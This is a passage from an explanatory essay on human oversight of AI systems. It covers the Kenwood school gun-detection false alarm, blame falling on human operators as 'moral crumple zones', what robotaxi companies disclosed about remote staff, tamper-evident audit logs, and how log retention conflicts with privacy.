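Sending alerts to more people may have made the error more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each recipient independently has a 5% chance of missing any given alert or cancellation. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one misses a cancellation is $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%. With three recipients, it is 14%, and the chance that all three miss a genuine alert is only one in 8,000. Another Maryland district, Charles County, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore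 County review how many people receive them.

The recipients also had no clear rule for settling disagreements. The EDPS checklist recommends a documented tie-breaker for when overseers disagree with each other or with a system's high-confidence output. Such a rule matters because a call to the police is hard to take back. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

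### The moral crumple zone

After the incident, the superintendent told reporters that the program was supposed to signal an alert for people to check, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Both Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended, which would leave only a person to blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people wrongly blame a system's failure on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

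Oversight rules can create such zones. Green (2022) argues that these rules shift responsibility from agency leaders and technology vendors to operators. The EDPS briefing on human oversight warns organisations against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The radiographer in the ambulance is an obvious person to blame, because her name is on the record and the hospital with the wrong labels is far away.

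The principal at Kenwood fits the description less well, having had considerable control over what happened next. A phone call to the security office would probably have prevented the police response, although the principal had no control over how the system displayed cancellations. The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is also a mixed case. The safety driver was at fault for watching a television programme on her phone, but US investigators also found that Uber had done too little to ensure that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

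There is a good argument for holding a named person responsible anyway. Someone who knows she will have to explain her decision has a reason to look carefully, and if everyone shares responsibility equally, each may assume somebody else is checking. Patients and their families also deserve to hear from someone who can explain why she acted as she did. Removing personal responsibility because the system is complicated would excuse people who were actually careless.

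Whether this works depends on which mistakes bring blame. Let $p$ be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the model is wrong. Let $B_o$ be the blame she expects for wrongly overriding it and $B_a$ the blame for wrongly accepting it. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override the model when

$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o+B_a}$$

If a reviewer is blamed equally for wrongly overriding a model and for wrongly accepting its output, she overrides it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. This is sensible if both mistakes do equal harm. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she waits until she is 80% sure the model is wrong. She may be very careful in the second case, but much of her care goes into protecting herself from blame.

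The EDPS briefing says that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. It also describes experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's advice than an unfair one's, and tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. The experiments didn't test blame directly, but they suggest that what an employer rewards can outweigh a reviewer's formal responsibility.

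The most defensible rule is to hold people responsible for what they could reasonably see and change. A radiographer should answer for ignoring a patient who was struggling to breathe, but not for being unaware of another hospital's labels. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should respond to failures with a root-cause analysis instead of looking for a scapegoat. Investigators can still conclude that someone was careless, provided they also examine her workload, her training and the screen she was using.

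### What robotaxi companies disclose about remote staff

Outsiders can't make that judgement about remote staff without basic facts about their work. The robotaxi companies gave some of these facts in their answers to Senator Markey, such as the size of Waymo's team and whether a company's staff could drive a car or only advise it.

All seven companies withheld how often staff intervene. This is probably the most important omission, because the number of agents means little without it. In the earlier staffing example, each Waymo car needed two minutes of help every two hours, and the 70 agents could cope. If each car needed that help every hour, the work would require 100 agents, and 70 could not keep up. Both rates are invented but consistent with what Waymo disclosed. An agent's hasty mistake would look like carelessness at the first rate and a result of understaffing at the second.

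Tesla also withheld its figures for network delay, which matter more at Tesla because its operators can drive a car remotely. If an operator hit something at 8 mph, an investigator would need to know whether the operator reacted late or saw the obstacle late because of network delay.

The companies may have legitimate reasons to keep some numbers from competitors, but they could give a regulator the intervention rates, the slowest response times and the number of requests each agent handles in an hour, and publish only a summary. In the Austin school bus incident, the remote agent's wrong answer is public, but to judge that agent fairly, investigators would also need to know how long the agent had to look and how many other requests were waiting.

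### What audit logs can prove

A useful log traces a decision across organisations. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the system's recommendation to the action and its effects. This chain includes a separate entry for every handoff between AI agents. Such entries would also help with handoffs between people. At Kenwood, one would have shown whether the principal passed on a live alert or a cancelled one.

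Investigators also have to know that nobody has rewritten the log. One way to ensure this is a hash chain, in which each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint $h_i$ that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

As a toy example, let $H$ triple the previous fingerprint, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 5 give the fingerprints 12, 66 and 03. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the last two fingerprints become 67 and 06, and anyone who kept the original final fingerprint, 03, will notice the change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different history with the same fingerprint.

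Whoever runs the log could still alter an entry and recompute everything after it. A blockchain makes this harder by giving copies to several parties, who have to agree on each new entry. A blockchain seems unnecessary for 20 hospitals that already know each other. They could run an ordinary log and send each other its latest fingerprint every night, which would expose any later change to entries made before that night.

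These measures don't make the entries true. A blockchain can preserve a hospital's statement that it checked its labels, but it can't show that anyone did. A digital signature shows only that someone used the radiologist's key, and that could have been a colleague at an unlocked computer. The log also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An entry such as "confirmed after two seconds" records a click without showing that the radiologist looked, though it gives the hospital good reason to ask whether she did.

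Logs are also useless if nobody reads them or if they no longer exist. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. Including different outcomes matters for the scanner because an audit of urgent cases alone would never find a missed collapsed lung. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the incident. A company that kept comparable logs for only the AI Act's minimum of six months would have deleted them by then.

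A company that deletes logs early to protect itself in court takes a risk under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this. The rule helps an injured patient, who could hardly prove on her own what happened inside a federated model.

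### Traceability and privacy

To trace a fault to its source, a federation would ideally keep every hospital's updates, every version of the model and every reviewer's decisions. But the EDPS warns that someone may be able to extract personal data from updates, so federations can't assume the updates are anonymous. Although an archive of updates would help investigators find the hospital with the wrong labels, it would also give an attacker years of material to analyse.

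The hospitals could instead keep their individual updates secret unless a serious incident occurs. Each hospital would store its own update and publish only a hash computed from the update and a secret random number. After an incident, an independent auditor would ask the hospitals to reveal both and would check them against the published hashes.

A hospital could still cheat by publishing the fingerprint of one update and sending the server another. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C sent updates of 3, 5 and 4, and secure aggregation gave the server their sum, 12. If C had published the fingerprint of 3 instead of 4, the opened updates would add up to 11. The auditor would know that at least one hospital had cheated, but not which one. Even honest updates would only show which hospital pulled the model in the wrong direction, and the auditor would still have to visit that hospital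 to find the labels.

Logs that nobody can change also conflict with the right to erasure. If a patient's details are on a blockchain, the hospitals can't simply delete them. Storing a fingerprint (a hash) of the patient's number instead isn't much safer. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second would find the right one in less than 17 minutes. Adding a secret random number before computing the fingerprint prevents this. If a hospital has to erase the patient's record, it can delete both the record and the secret number, leaving a fingerprint that nobody can realistically link to the patient.

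Detailed logs also expose the reviewers to scrutiny. A record of how long each radiologist spent on each scan could show that the night shift is overloaded, but a manager could also use it to punish the slowest reader, who may be the most careful. The federation should therefore let auditors see only team-wide patterns by default, and require a specific incident before anyone opens an individual's record. Radiologists should know these rules before logging starts, because a reviewer who expects to be judged on speed may approve scans too quickly.
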